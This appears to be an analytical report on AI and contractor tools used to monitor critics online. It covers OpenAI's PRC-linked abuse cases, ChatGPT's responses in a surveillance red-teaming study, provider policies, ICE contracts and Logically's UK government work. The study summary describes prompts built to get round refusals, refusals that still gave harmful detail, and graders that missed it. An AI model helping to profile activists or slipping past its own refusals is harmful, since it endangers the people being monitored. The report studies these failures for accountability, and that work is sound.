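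The cases in OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), published in October, follow the same pattern. One user asked for promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user said the client was a government. OpenAI saw these requests but saw no monitoring, and it could not verify whether any Chinese government entity had used the tool.

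Another user, probably connected to a government entity, asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when "high-risk" people classed as Uyghur-related were travelling. The proposal did not define "high-risk". This is political surveillance but not social listening, and OpenAI again saw only a document.

Two more users asked ChatGPT directly about critics. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and the other asked who organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers.

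OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) supports this with evidence from outside ChatGPT. A rare hashtag named in the status report appeared on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October. The campaign seems to have reached hardly anyone. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views, and according to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. The platforms probably did more to limit the campaign than ChatGPT's refusal did.

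The user's other reports describe a much larger effort to silence dissidents, with 300 operators in one province and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. They mention using AI for monitoring and profiling, mostly open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, run on the operators' own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it matched some of the harassment to public posts. For example, the user wrote that operators had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023.

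The user also described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. Even if that account is accurate, it doesn't show that software led the police to her.

In the June 2026 case, a group of accounts mostly produced political cartoons and short comments attacking US policy. According to OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), the users also wanted a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" information from "key persons" on social media, download their videos for analysis and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it. Some of the users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish where they worked.

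| Case | What OpenAI saw | What only the user claimed | Level reached by the monitoring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qianyue, February 2025 | Sales copy and code | Findings sent to embassies and agents | Advertised |
| "Probe", October 2025 | Requests for publicity and plans | A government client | Advertised |
| Police-linked account, February 2026 | Status reports, with some matching posts online | Monitoring and profiling with local models | Operated, on the user's word alone |
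| "Key persons" system, June 2026 | A request for a concept | No finished system | None |

### What ChatGPT gives a stranger

The threat reports cover users OpenAI caught, so they give little idea of how much help ChatGPT offers everyone else. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested this with 110 prompts in seven categories. Half were plain requests, and the rest were designed to get round refusals. Hussain, at Simon Fraser University in Canada, entered each prompt in a new session of the public web version of ChatGPT, without logging in. A response counted as substantive help if it gave real guidance on the task, but not if it declined the core request and added only general remarks.

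ChatGPT gave substantive help on 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the other 55 (73%). The table shows the combined results for all 110 requests.

| Category | Examples of requests | Prompts | Substantive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | Camera networks, biometric checkpoints | 15 | 12 |
| Individual targeting | Profiling people, predicting who will protest | 17 | 12 |
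| Surveillance code | Face matching, logging group chats | 17 | 11 |
| Privacy inference | Inferring health or immigration status | 16 | 11 |
| Disinformation and censorship | Fabricated news, networks of bots | 18 | 8 |
| Autonomous surveillance | Automatic monitoring of activists | 15 | 8 |
| Combined systems | Social scoring joined to camera networks | 12 | 11 |

Several plain requests resembled social listening. For one, ChatGPT wrote a program to record a Telegram group's messages, extract the names in them and rank the ten most influential accounts. For another, it described a system that would follow journalists and activists, flag their posts about officials and produce a daily briefing suggesting follow-up action against each person.

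A provider can't refuse every request like the Telegram one without also blocking researchers, who need much the same code to trace a rumour to a few accounts. The activist briefing is easier to judge because the request named the targets. Hussain found that ChatGPT often treated both kinds of request as routine technical work.

ChatGPT sometimes refused a request but still gave some help. When asked about using AI to suppress protests, it declined to give instructions but then described how such systems identify organisers. Automated graders can miss this kind of help. Hussain ran two graders on four responses that combined a refusal with potentially harmful code, and neither rated the responses as harmful overall.

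Hussain developed the prompts behind the 60% figure by trial and error against ChatGPT and did not sample them from real users. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often ChatGPT assists surveillance, and another set of prompts could produce a very different rate. The study covers one product from March to May 2026, and OpenAI does not disclose which model version answered. One person judged every response, although two AI models given the same task agreed with 84.5% to 95.5% of those judgments. Many of the prompts concerned cameras or microphones, not posts. The plain requests asked for a single paragraph or a piece of code, so ChatGPT's help was often only an outline.

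Much of the information ChatGPT gave Hussain is available elsewhere, and Hussain did not compare it with an ordinary web search. Hussain thinks a skilled surveillance engineer would probably manage without ChatGPT, while a state with limited technical capacity could gain more from it. A district police office would have limited technical capacity too, and it could use ChatGPT without an account, as Hussain did, so OpenAI would have no account to ban.

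### Rules for users and exceptions for governments

When OpenAI banned the Peer Review accounts, its policies prohibited communications surveillance and the unauthorised monitoring of individuals, including on behalf of authoritarian governments. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, forbid attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. They also forbid classifying people by their social behaviour or inferring sensitive attributes. The rule on private or sensitive information may not cover someone who only collects an activist's public posts, but using those posts to infer the activist's political views would probably break the rule on inferring sensitive attributes.

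Users also need OpenAI's approval for work in national security, intelligence or law enforcement. OpenAI has added law enforcement since October 2025, when the equivalent rule in its *Usage policies* named only national security and intelligence.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addresses social listening more directly. Its *Usage Policy* bans tracking people without their consent by monitoring their "online activities, communications, or associations". It also bans building or improving tools for this purpose, which would cover debugging the Qianyue code. The current version's effective date is 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. The policy permits aggregated or anonymised analysis as long as nobody uses the results for a banned purpose. In the fuel-price example, an analyst could therefore use Claude to group posts by claim, but not to find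 out who started the protest call.

The licence in Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* requires users to follow the company's *Use Policy*, which forbids collecting or inferring sensitive personal information "without rights and consents required by applicable laws". Because this clause depends on local law, it offers the least protection where the law already does little for critics. The Thai and Indian data protection laws, for example, have broad exemptions for state security or public order, so police there may not need anyone's consent.

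Meta's newer Muse Glimmer model has fewer licence conditions. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released it for local use under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that does not restrict what people use the software for.

All three companies can make exceptions for governments. Meta decides case by case whether agencies can use Llama for otherwise prohibited purposes. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* gives the example of legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, which includes identifying covert influence campaigns. But TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* reports that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

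OpenAI can grant selected partners conditional exceptions. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, which it defines to include "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring and retaliation against people for the lawful exercise of their rights. "Domestic" covers only people within the government's own jurisdiction, so a state's use of a tool like Qianyue to watch protesters abroad would fall outside that definition.

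OpenAI would have other grounds to reject such a customer, since it has promised to consider human rights, legal accountability and oversight. But the principles also allow for allies that "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and OpenAI may take their strategic alignment into account. It could therefore still accept a government whose courts cannot restrain its police.

The surveillance limits in OpenAI's contract with the US Department of War are narrower still. OpenAI lists mass domestic surveillance among its three "red lines", according to *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). In March 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an additional clause against intentional "domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals", as quoted by Townhall. That wording does not protect foreign critics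 who live outside the US.

The rules a customer must follow can also depend on which company sells the access. According to TechRadar, the Pentagon had used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service, which was not subject to the same policies. Other companies now need OpenAI's approval to offer direct access to its models.

### Bans as access control

A ban works best when the monitoring itself depends on the provider. If Qianyue had sent every post to OpenAI for analysis, closing the account would have stopped that analysis immediately. The operators could have switched to another model, but they would have had to test it and perhaps rewrite their instructions. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed, so anyone who needs those models has to use a service that can cut them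 off. But sorting posts by topic or stance often doesn't require them.

Bans also come late. The police-linked user still had access about two weeks after ChatGPT refused to plan the Takaichi campaign. Waiting can give investigators more information, as it did here with the status report that identified the hashtag, but it also lets the user keep working. A ban doesn't reliably keep people out, either. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, but the users in the June 2026 case had reached it through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and they could try the same thing with a new account.

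Refusals act sooner than bans because they can block one function before the user gets an answer, but they are less consistent. ChatGPT refused to plan the Takaichi campaign, yet it edited reports on such operations and gave storage advice for a system whose stated purpose was to watch "key persons". Losing that help could delay a project at an office with few technical staff, but the police-linked user apparently had colleagues and other models to turn to.

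### Bans as auditing

OpenAI is better placed to audit because it has a record of what users ask, investigators who read at least some of it, and the power to act. Without that record, the public would probably not have heard of Qianyue or the "probe". The investigators also compared the record with public posts to establish that the Takaichi campaign was real.

However, OpenAI only has records of activity on its own servers. These can include a sales pitch or a faulty piece of code, but not the list of protesters that a finished program produces on someone else's computer. This is why the threat reports contain much more detail about the tools' design than about their use.

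OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, and it calls those from October 2025 a "limited snapshot". All the surveillance projects described here involve users it links to China, but the lack of similar reports about police in Thailand or India does not mean that they never use ChatGPT to monitor critics. OpenAI has warned US politicians about Chinese AI while promoting its own as "democratic AI", so it has a commercial interest in publishing these cases. The hashtag evidence is public and can be checked without relying on OpenAI.

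Outsiders have few ways to check OpenAI's enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading AI developers reviewed in 2023 published their usage rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. OpenAI can miss abusive accounts, and it can also ban legitimate ones. A human rights group that asks ChatGPT to translate protest announcements sends requests much like those of the Peer Review users. Users can appeal, but OpenAI decides the appeals itself.

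Approved government customers are even harder to audit. OpenAI accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It wants government officials with the necessary authority and access to oversee high-risk uses, supported by audit logs where the risk warrants it. But in a country with weak rule of law, those officials may work for the minister who ordered the monitoring.

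## Zignal Labs and US immigration enforcement: the same product, a new buyer

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, bought a licence for Zignal Labs, software that had earlier supplied newspapers with figures on election misinformation. The public learned of the purchase because US agencies publish many of their contracts, and reporters and civil liberties groups read them. ICE has also hired contractors to monitor what people say about it, and some of them have reportedly compiled files on its critics.

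### From election rumours to immigration enforcement

Zignal Labs, a Silicon Valley company, became known for media and election analytics. The New York Times and The Washington Post quoted its counts of misleading claims around the 2020 presidential election. In January 2021 the Post reported Zignal's finding that mentions of election fraud on several social media sites fell by 73%, from 2.5 million to 688,000, in the week after Twitter banned Donald Trump. The Post presented this as a drop in misinformation, though a count of mentions can include posts by people who reject the claim. Zignal also found a 95% drop in use of #FightForTrump, a hashtag people had posted before the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol. Researchers can use such counts to understand how a crowd formed, and police could use the same search to follow later protests.

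Zignal turned more towards defence and intelligence customers from 2021, though it already had government customers. RSN's *ICE Is Building a Social Media Panopticon*, a reprint of a Verge article, mentions a 2019 contract with the Secret Service and work for the departments of Defense and Transportation. Zignal also analysed public reports of weather events for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

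HigherGov's *Zignal* (2025) reproduces a procurement forecast, dated 10 September 2025, that includes ICE's plan to buy the software. ICE expected to spend $2 million to $5 million over three years, for use by its investigative arm, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI). *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media*, a Lever article carried by Jacobin, reports a five-year licence for $5.7 million, sold through the reseller Carahsoft Technology and made public the same month. That is $1.14 million a year, within the forecast's annual range of about $0.67 million to $1.67 million.

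Part of the forecast reads like an advertisement for brand managers. According to the forecast, Zignal lets clients follow in real time who is "talking about them in relevant topics". Those people are customers if the client is a soft drink company, but for ICE they include people who protest against its raids. The forecast also lists "actionable intelligence" and better location data as expected benefits, but does not mention misinformation.

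In a brochure marked confidential but available online, Zignal claims to analyse more than eight billion posts a day with AI and to give clients "curated detection feeds", presumably streams of posts that match a chosen subject. At that volume, a classifier that wrongly flagged one post in 100,000 would raise 80,000 false alarms a day. Filtering by keyword first would reduce that number, but the client would then have to decide which words suggest a threat.

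ICE bought Zignal's software, but there is no public evidence of how the agency has used it, including which feeds it set up or whether a Zignal alert has led to an arrest. Critics quoted by The Lever predict that ICE will use the software against immigrants for political speech.

ICE describes Zignal's tool as cloud-based. If Zignal hosts it, the company may be able to see ICE's searches and suspend the agency's access. Platforms that supply the posts may also forbid using them for surveillance. Zignal did not immediately answer The Verge's questions about the contract, and there is no public sign that it has restricted ICE's searches.

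### Counting "negative references"

ICE was much clearer about what it wanted to find in a request for another service. In February 2025 The Intercept reported that the agency was looking for a contractor to protect its leaders, staff and buildings by monitoring the internet. ICE wrote in its statement of objectives that threats had increased over the previous two years, and that many had begun online and since expanded to physical attacks on its facilities and employees' homes.

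The request covered more than threats. ICE wanted the contractor to rate social media sentiment as positive, neutral or negative, and to report the "total number of negative references to ICE". Many press offices collect similar figures, which don't identify anyone, but the same contractor would also compile files on individuals. After identifying a threat, it would have 24 hours to report what it could find about the author, including their full name, date of birth, Social Security number, address, employer, vehicle registration and criminal history. If these details were incomplete, ICE would accept a photograph, a possible university or the names of possible relatives. ICE also asked for psychological profiles, facial recognition and the content of deleted messages.

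ICE's loose definition of people of interest included anyone whose potentially violent language had "reached a level of concern", and one warning sign was "empathy" with a group that has violent tendencies. The contractor would also search for possible disruptions to ICE operations, which could include a call to block the road outside a detention centre, even if it threatened no one.

The document limits contractors to publicly available sources and bars them from contacting the people they are watching or using software to get around access restrictions. ICE also asked them to recover deleted messages and find out which websites a person had visited before making a threat. It is hard to see how they could do either without breaking these rules.

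ICE may not have reviewed the text very closely, since its list of required sources includes Vine and StumbleUpon, which both closed by 2018. The Intercept found that the document was nearly identical to one from 2020, which led to a $5.5 million contract with the defence and intelligence firm Barbaricum. The practice predates Trump's second term. Another contractor, Giant Oak, searched for "derogatory" posts about the United States to inform immigration decisions under both Trump and Joe Biden.

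A separate ICE plan would create round-the-clock monitoring teams. According to NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists*, which cites Wired, ICE wanted 12 contractors in Vermont and 16 in California to find leads for deportation raids. Techdirt's *How ICE's Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) notes that ICE published a request for information. Agencies use such requests to ask companies what they could provide, so this one doesn't show that the teams exist.

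### The Amivero contract and the files on critics

The plan to count negative references did lead to a contract. On 1 December 2026 the Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, reported on ICE's final work statement for bidders, dated 28 May 2025. According to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), the statement named nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Bluesky and Reddit, and asked for daily summaries that flagged negative references. ICE also wanted the contractor to track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months.

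Sixteen companies bid, and Amivero, a small firm in Virginia, won the order on 22 September 2025. The order is worth up to $8.19 million over three years, and ICE has committed $3.4 million of that. An average of 15 full-time staff work on it.

Much of the coverage of the December investigation describes what contractors are allowed to do, which is not evidence that they have done it. Maxwell (2026), in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*, writes that the programme "allows" them to create profiles that include locations and deleted messages. The Intercept had reported similar requirements 22 months before the investigation. The newer documents show that ICE kept the request for negative references after that report and then hired a company.

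The Amivero contract belongs to ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the agency's employees. Privacy rules that ICE approved in August 2025 also allow the office to run searches on members of the public. ICE does not directly notify people whose posts it collects. According to its privacy assessment, people can avoid collection only by not posting or by limiting who can see their posts.

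In the same assessment, ICE states that its searches rely on "threat-based keywords". That would be a form of purpose limitation, but it is hard to reconcile with the instructions to bidders, which call for a count of negative references. A search limited to threats would miss most criticism, so it could not produce a reliable count. ICE may have narrowed the count since May 2025, or its keywords may catch much more than threats.

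The best evidence of actual use is a Wall Street Journal investigation from August 2026, summarised by YAC News. Citing federal documents, contractors and former HSI agents, the Journal reported that the office had coordinated much of ICE's campaign against online critics. The office's contractors prepare daily reports and compile dossiers on people they flag that include many of the personal details listed in the 2025 request. YAC News adds that agents from the office have tracked critics to their homes, a hotel and a polling station. MATR's *UC Berkeley uncovers ICE's plans to surveil social media in real time* (2026) mentions a content creator who received a written warning.

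These reports come closer than the Thai or Vietnamese evidence to connecting a monitoring contract with a visit from agents, but they don't show which software found a particular critic or that a particular dossier led to a visit. The monitoring has clearly reached the level of "operated". It was probably also used against people, though no public account traces a case from beginning to end.

ICE also tracked activists before it bought Zignal. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the agency used social media to follow the campaigns of Migrant Justice, a farm workers' group in Vermont. ICE compiled dossiers on members' activities and social circles and located people for arrest. Newer software could make such work faster and extend it to groups ICE has never heard of.

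### ZeroFox and the safety of staff

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, signed a $15 million contract for software from ZeroFox, a company that searches social media and the dark web for leaked data. The Intercept's *ICE Is Paying a Controversial AI Firm to Hide the Identities* reports on a leaked memo in which ICE's acting director told employees that ZeroFox would help protect them and their families from doxing, the publication of someone's personal details.

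Searching for an officer's home address is a narrower task than counting criticism, and people in many jobs pay for this service. But the contract is with HSI's intelligence office, and neither the contract nor the memo describes how the programme will work. One ICE official told The Intercept that the programme sounded like "inside surveillance" and worried that the agency could use it to find whistleblowers. Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accepted that people may want to limit what others publish about them, but objected to using the programme to shield officers from public accountability, especially when the information is already public.

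In 2015, during unrest over the death of Freddie Gray after his arrest, ZeroFox offered its services to Baltimore for free and sent the police a list of "threat actors". The list described peaceful Black Lives Matter organisers as physical threats. ZeroFox's co-founders later said that the classifications probably reflected the organisers' follower counts, and that "physical" meant they were acting in real life, not only online. Under those criteria, anyone with a large following who leads a march would be classified as a physical threat.

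| Purchase or plan | Value | Stage | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zignal licence | $5.7 million over five years | Bought | None |
| Threat monitoring by Amivero | Up to $8.19 million over three years | Operated | Reports and dossiers by the office's contractors; no complete case linking one to a visit |
| ZeroFox software | $15 million | Bought | Programme for staff announced; details unknown |
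| Round-the-clock teams | Not known | Requested | None |

ICE has also bought tools that track people's movements. ScheerPost's *DHS is buying access to real time location data* (2026) reports a $2.3 million contract, awarded without competition in September 2025, for Penlink's Tangles and Webloc, which collect location data as well as online information. An agency with both kinds of tool could search for a critic's post with one and the critic's location with the other, though no public record shows ICE combining Zignal with Webloc this way.

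### Threats and criticism

DHS says its officers face coordinated campaigns of violence, citing increases of 1,300% in assaults, 3,200% in vehicle attacks and 8,000% in death threats since Trump returned to office. It calls any allegation that it is trying to suppress free speech "categorically FALSE" and denies conducting mass surveillance. DHS also says its subpoenas for the identities of social media users came from investigations into threats and doxing.

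The percentages are hard to interpret because DHS would not give the annual number of death threats behind its figure. An 8,000% increase means 81 times as many threats, which could be a rise from 1 to 81 or from 1,000 to 81,000. Either would justify investigating the threats, but the second would be a much stronger reason for a permanent monitoring operation.

Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer at DHS, argues that threats against officers cannot justify the wholesale collection of personal information. Lauren Regan, a lawyer who has represented several people investigated over their posts, told the Journal that her clients had said rude things about ICE but "nothing that comes close to true threats". Her clients may not be typical, since someone who made a serious threat might need a criminal defence lawyer instead.

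ICE could reasonably argue that growing hostility sometimes comes before an attack, but it could measure that trend without storing its critics' names. It could also use software to search for an employee's name or address alongside violent language, have a person check the results and discard everything else. ICE's request went well beyond this by asking one contractor to measure criticism, profile people and locate them.

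### The unions' case against visa monitoring

The main lawsuit challenges a programme that extends beyond one product. In October 2025 three trade unions (the United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers) sued DHS and the State Department. ICE is also a defendant. In EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the unions allege that the government monitors the opinions of people lawfully in the country on visas or green cards, and threatens to punish those whose views it dislikes.

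According to the unions, software and analysts at DHS search people's online activity for disfavoured views, and DHS sends some of the results to the State Department. Officials there may run their own searches before considering whether to revoke the person's visa. A revocation allows DHS to arrest the person and begin deportation proceedings. The complaint cites press reports that a State Department initiative called "Catch and Revoke" includes AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts.

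Some of the punishments are public. On 14 October 2025 the State Department revoked six people's visas over their comments about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and posted examples of what they had written. This shows that the government acted against people for their speech, but not that it used AI to find the comments. The unions also cite March 2026 guidance that allows officials to deny a green card to someone who criticised Israel online.

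The government describes its purpose differently. A State Department spokesperson said the department would keep revoking visas from people who put "the safety of our citizens at risk", and accused them of anti-American, pro-terrorist and antisemitic hate. That classification is part of the dispute, because the unions say officials treat ordinary political speech as support for terrorism.

Visa holders are also less able to avoid collection than ICE's privacy assessment implies. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the unions object to a requirement that people already in the country make their social media profiles public when they reapply for a visa. A student who hides posts from ICE might then have to reveal them to the State Department.

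### Evidence of chilled speech

The unions surveyed members about whether they had changed their social media activity because of the monitoring. EFF's announcement of the case, reprinted in beSpacific's *Labor Unions, EFF Sue Trump Administration to Stop Ideological Surveillance*, gives these results for respondents who knew about the programme:

| Union | All respondents aware of it | Noncitizens aware of it |
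|---|---|---|
| UAW | More than 60% changed their activity | More than 80% |
| CWA | More than 30% | More than 40% |

These are large effects, but the percentages don't apply to all union members. People who had changed their behaviour may have been more willing to answer, and the figures leave out anyone who had never heard of the programme. The unions also collected the figures for a lawsuit in which showing harm helps their case. Still, the gap between noncitizens and respondents overall is what one would expect if people feared losing their immigration status.

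Respondents most often changed what they posted about the Trump administration and its policies, according to EFF. Many also changed what they did offline, for example by avoiding rallies or not publicly identifying with the union. One declined to report a claim of wage theft. The unions add in their complaint that some members gave up leadership roles or stayed out of union elections, and that some prospective members decided not to join.

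These offline effects also matter legally. In *Laird v. Tatum*, a 1972 case about the US Army's surveillance of civilian political activity, the Supreme Court held that people could not sue merely because the existence of surveillance made them afraid to speak, and that they needed a more specific harm. The unions can point to lost participation and the resources they spent to make up for it.

The survey cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of officials' threats. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles green cards, warned online that "EVERYONE should be on notice" and that its social media vetting "never stops". That warning could silence people even if the agency had no capable software. A tool that nobody knew about would have less effect on what people post, though officials could still use it to find them.

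On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused the government's request to dismiss the case (EFF, 2026). Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, calls this the unions' first major ruling. The ruling lets the unions continue their case, but it doesn't decide whether the programme is lawful or order the government to stop it. The unions want a permanent injunction against the programme and the use of the information it has already collected.

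### Whether exposure limited the monitoring

So far, publicity has not visibly stopped any of these purchases. The Intercept exposed the request for negative references in February 2025, but ICE repeated it in May and hired Amivero in September. In India, public anger and a court case ended the national government's 2018 plan for a monitoring hub before it began work. ICE faced less public pressure before buying the Zignal licence, because the forecast appeared only 20 days before the expected award.

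Procurement records show the supplier, the price and sometimes the purpose, but not the searches that officers run. The public learned more about how the tools were used from contractors, former agents and leaked documents. Court cases can add to this because officials testify under oath. The unions' complaint, for example, quotes testimony that ICE and State Department officials gave at a trial in Massachusetts in July 2025.

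American courts can restrain the government before a full trial. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked a policy that had probably targeted people unlawfully for protected viewpoints and content moderation work. A search inside a monitoring tool is harder to challenge than a stated policy like that one, because the person affected may never find out about it. The unions waited almost a year after filing their complaint for a ruling that let their case continue, and no order in that case has stopped the monitoring.

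Publicity may increase the chilling effect while the monitoring continues, since people censor themselves only if they know or suspect that someone is watching. Keeping the monitoring secret would not protect them, because agents could still turn up at their homes. But reporting alone only informs critics of the risk. To make them safer, a court, Congress or the supplier would have to restrict what ICE may search for and check that it complied.

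## Logically: a company that promised to police its clients' purposes

The British company Logically sold narrative monitoring to governments and promised to check how they used it. Zignal is not known to have done the same with ICE. Logically also ran a certified fact-checking unit, so it had a reputation for impartiality to protect.

### Where the promise came from

Lyric Jain founded Logically in 2017 and began with an app that checked news stories for the public. People used it during elections and the early pandemic, then gradually stopped. The company turned to governments and social media platforms instead, according to *From WhatsApp to the World*, a 2023 Stanford case study by Henkel and Brown.

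On 1 March 2021 Logically launched Logically Intelligence, a monitoring tool for governments and non-governmental organisations. The Hill's *Startup bets on artificial intelligence to counter misinformation* reports that the tool collected content from tens of thousands of websites and social media platforms and grouped it into narratives. A client could follow a claim from a fringe site to a mainstream one, look for networks of fake accounts and flag posts to the platforms.

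Jain made the promise in an interview that Mashable published the same day. He said Logically monitored how clients used the platform and allowed uses other than monitoring misinformation only if its ethics board approved them. According to The Hill, the company had a list of permissible uses and "plans to monitor" how clients used the tool, so the monitoring may not yet have been in place.

### How the ethics board was meant to work

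Logically's undated policy statement, *Ethics and Transparency*, describes checks before and after a sale. Before signing a contract, Logically would examine the client country's political system and the independence of its courts. It would not work with political parties, religious organisations or "unaccredited public bodies". No project could go ahead if the company's ethics reviewers and Ethics Committee thought it broke the rules. A board subcommittee led by the company's chairman enforced a binding Ethics Charter.

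After a sale, Logically could end a contract if it found the client using the product for a prohibited purpose. Its annual report to the European Union for 2024, *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, gives "unlawful surveillance" as an example. This ban, like the one in Meta's licence for Llama, depends on local law, so it offers little protection in a country like Vietnam.

Reviewing a country's courts is a better safeguard for such places, because it could stop a sale before the client received anything. But the review depended on a board that also had to keep the company in business.

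Logically's filings suggest that it could check much less after a sale. In a report to the EU for the second half of 2022, Logically said it had "no oversight of what actions users take" after reading material on the platform. It repeated the point in its report for 2024. Both times, it was explaining why it couldn't measure whether the platform's labels and warnings worked, so it was not necessarily retracting Jain's promise. A company can record a client's searches without knowing what the client does with the results. For example, Logically might have seen a police force search for posts about a protest without knowing that officers then visited the organiser's home.

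That gap weakens one of the company's rules. Under its 2022 client policy, Logically would refuse a contract if the client was reasonably likely to use its findings to cause undue harm or undermine anyone's human rights. It could estimate that likelihood before signing, but by its own account it could not check later whether its estimate was right.

### The reports for the British government

Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit, part of the government department for culture and media, began its Covid-19 work in March 2020. Powerbase's *Counter Disinformation Unit* notes that it had already operated during the 2019 elections. Logically won its first contract from the department in January 2021, two months before Jain's promise. Fang (2024), in *British AI Firm Helped Censor Activists and Journalists*, puts that contract at £400,000 and the total from the department at £1.2 million. The health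 department awarded Logically about £1.3 million more for work that included watching for threats to prominent people in the vaccination programme.

Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, uncovered documents showing what Logically and several government teams had recorded. Some of the people in them had criticised government policy without any evident falsehood:

| Person | What they had said or done | Who recorded it |
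|---|---|---|
| Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch | Criticised vaccine passports | Logically |
| Alexandre de Figueiredo, vaccine confidence researcher | Questioned vaccine passports and the mass vaccination of children | Logically |
| Mark Johnson, campaigner at Big Brother Watch | Shared a petition on Parliament's website | Probably Logically |
| Lord Sumption, former Supreme Court judge | Opposed lockdowns on civil liberties grounds | Counter Disinformation Unit |
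| David Davis, Conservative MP | Opposed vaccine passports | Rapid Response Unit |
| Andy Burnham, Labour mayor of Manchester | Criticised a lack of support for businesses | Rapid Response Unit |

The Rapid Response Unit belonged to a different department, the Cabinet Office, and no public evidence shows that Logically worked on its reports. Big Brother Watch's *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023) also names the Labour leader Keir Starmer and the journalists Peter Hitchens and Julia Hartley-Brewer, but its findings cover both units. Accounts sometimes disagree about which unit monitored a particular person. Big Brother Watch attributes the monitoring of the Oxford academic Carl Heneghan to the Rapid Response Unit, while *Counter disinformation unit*, an online encyclopedia entry, attributes it to the culture department's team, though both may have monitored him.

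An official who found de Figueiredo's tweet in one of the "Mis/Disinformation" reports that Fang describes could reasonably assume that it was false or misleading, even if Logically had another reason to include lawful critics. A report on public opinion about vaccine passports, for example, would be incomplete without their best-known opponents. In a published case study, Logically also classed the hashtag of Keep Britain Free, a group that opposed closing schools and businesses, as part of an "anti-vax" narrative, although people can oppose school closures without opposing vaccines.

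Fang's article is openly hostile to Logically, and some of its complaints concern ordinary disputes over fact-checks. Big Brother Watch is not neutral either, since its staff appear in the reports. The evidence about the entries is stronger because it comes from documents, and it supports classifying Logically's monitoring as "operated".

What happened to the people Logically recorded is less clear. The Counter Disinformation Unit could rebut posts, flag them to platforms or respond with public health campaigns. Big Brother Watch writes that ministers admitted intervening personally in the unit's work over speech they considered "inappropriate". No public evidence connects any of Logically's entries to an arrest or fine.

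### The government's defence and the outside checks

In a written answer about the 2023 investigation, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, the government said the unit monitored "narratives, trends and attempts to artificially manipulate the information environment". It denied monitoring individuals but said names and account handles could appear "incidentally" because they were part of public posts. It cited a provision of data protection law that covers tasks in the public interest.

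Big Brother Watch disputes this in *Fact checking the Government's 'fact sheet' on the Counter Disinformation Unit*, arguing that the unit's reports contain a significant amount of general political comment and criticism of government policy. Johnson's petition is one of the group's examples.

Both descriptions may be accurate. A search for posts about vaccine passports will find Carlo without targeting her, because she campaigned against them. If officials only wanted to follow the argument, they could have asked Logically to remove the names before it delivered the report. They would have needed account names to investigate suspected fake accounts, but Carlo and de Figueiredo were posting as themselves.

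The campaigners also argue that the government's monitoring units had no proper legal basis, according to Law Gazette. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on Logically's reports. The government gave its justification in a written answer to Parliament's questions, but did not explain why a petition on Parliament's own website belonged in a disinformation report.

Logically did not respond to Fang's repeated requests for comment. The closest it has come to a public defence is in its first EU report, which describes a social media post as personal data that someone has "knowingly shared". Logically would analyse such a post if it was relevant to a client's project. That test is much broader than whether the post is false, and it leaves the client to decide what is relevant. Jain described a narrower role for governments in *5 Q's for Lyric Jain, Founder and CEO of Logically*, telling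 Mueller that they should not be "arbiters of what's true or not".

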